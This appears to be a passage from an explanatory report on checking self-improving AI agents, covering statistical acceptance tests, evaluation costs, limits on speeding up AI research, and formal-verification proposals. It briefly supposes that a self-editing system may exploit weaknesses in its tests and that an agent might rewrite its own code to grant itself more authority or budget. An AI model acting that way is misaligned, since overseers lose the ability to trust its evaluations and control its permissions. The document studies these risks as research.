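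In a test on numerical problems, a quick check accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs, while the full method never did. The full method also solved slightly more problems, 77.7% compared with 75.8%, but used nearly nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test for each change also accepted no such changes, and it gave slightly better results with fewer comparisons than the full method, so the lifetime limit brought no benefit in this test.

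#### How much evidence a small gain needs

The cost rises quickly for small improvements. Wu and colleagues show that for one standard test,

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

comparisons are enough to accept an improvement of size μ with probability at least 1 − β. To detect a ten-point gain 90% of the time on the tenth test, about 3,700 comparisons are enough. A one-point gain takes 100 times as many, about 370,000.

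In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, or nearly $6 per task. At that price, comparing two agents over 3,700 task runs each would cost about $43,000, and 370,000 runs each would cost $4.3 million. Better tests may need less data, but a developer who accepts one-point gains after a few hundred tasks is mostly guessing that the new agent is better.

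#### When the guarantee runs out

The guarantee also depends on testing the system under the conditions in which it will run. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines similar tests with a correction for edits that change those conditions. The paper doesn't prove that the combination is safe when the system chooses its own edits and may learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests.

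*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) adds that a better validation score isn't enough if the system can keep expanding the set of changes available to it. With enough choices, it can find one that fits the validation data by chance. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise argues that the quality of verification and evaluation limits how far a system can reliably improve.

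A fixed error budget can eventually stop a system from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any single test is capped, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even if the system runs forever. Later tests require stronger evidence, and at some point the system can't collect enough. Gathering more evidence for later tests can avoid this, but it takes more resources.

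### Which parts of AI research can be checked

These results suggest a way to sort the work that goes into a better AI system:

| Work | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels, compilers and numerical code | Compare the results with a slow, trusted version, or prove them equivalent | Rounding errors and untested inputs |
| Architectures, training data, training recipes and harnesses | Train or run the candidate and measure its performance | Noise, cost and gains that disappear at larger scale |
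| Choice of research questions, good judgement and safe behaviour | Ask people or models to judge | No agreed specification |

Automated search has its clearest advantage in the first row, which includes AlphaEvolve's improvement to the kernel that helped train Gemini.

Searches in the second row can also succeed, as with Lion, but the evidence takes more computation to get. Yang and colleagues describe DCLM, a project that used models to select training data. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on its data reached 64% on a broad knowledge test and needed 40% less computation than the previous best. The researchers had to train models on the data to measure this.

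It is also much easier to show that one trained model is better than another than to do the same for training recipes. In the image experiment, each final test took about half a minute. But a recipe can do well once because of a lucky random start, so a fair comparison needs many training runs. The initial training took 1.75 hours, and repeating it 1,000 times would take about 73 days on the same GPU. For a large language model, even a second run may be too expensive.

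The work in the third row is the hardest to automate safely. Systems such as Veritas can write checks for individual tasks, but nobody can write a test that covers every situation in which an AI system should behave well. Yang and colleagues expect future systems to evaluate themselves continuously. That would provide more feedback, but the evaluator would need a reliable check of its own.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

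Suppose 30% of the work in AI research is easy to check and automation makes it ten times faster. If the whole project used to take 100 days, the other 70 days stay the same and the automated part takes three. The project now takes 73 days, so it is only 100/73, or about 1.37, times faster. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Even if the 30% took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 1.43. To make the whole project three times as fast, a tenfold speed-up would have to cover about 74% of the work.

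The formula assumes that the amount and mix of work stay the same. Faster coding could let researchers run more experiments or replace slow tasks with faster ones, which would increase the benefit. If experiments have to wait for computing time, writing their code faster may hardly help.

The AI companies' own figures suggest that automation is spreading quickly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more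 than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

None of these figures measures how much faster the research has become overall. If Claude did its 26% in no time and everything else stayed the same, Anthropic's research would be 1.35 times as fast. The speed-up could become much larger if the share keeps growing, but only if the companies can also check the results of less well-defined work.

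### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to prove what an AI system will do once people use it. They combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a limit on how often an AI controller will overload a power line. As with Lean, the same verifier could check the work of a much more capable successor. AI systems could also help build the world model and the specification, and people would review both.

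Critics reply that the world model is the weak point. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that people can't describe the physical world accurately enough to get equally strong guarantees about it. Engineers have good models of power lines, but nobody has a model of the human body or of society accurate enough to prove that a new drug or a political message is harmless. Specifying what "harmless" means would be just as hard.

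The proposal is more promising for properties of software. One goal for future research listed in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* is to guarantee that an agent can't give itself more authority or a larger budget by rewriting its own code. That would require an accurate model of the software and its permissions, but not of society. The agent could still misuse the permissions it already has.
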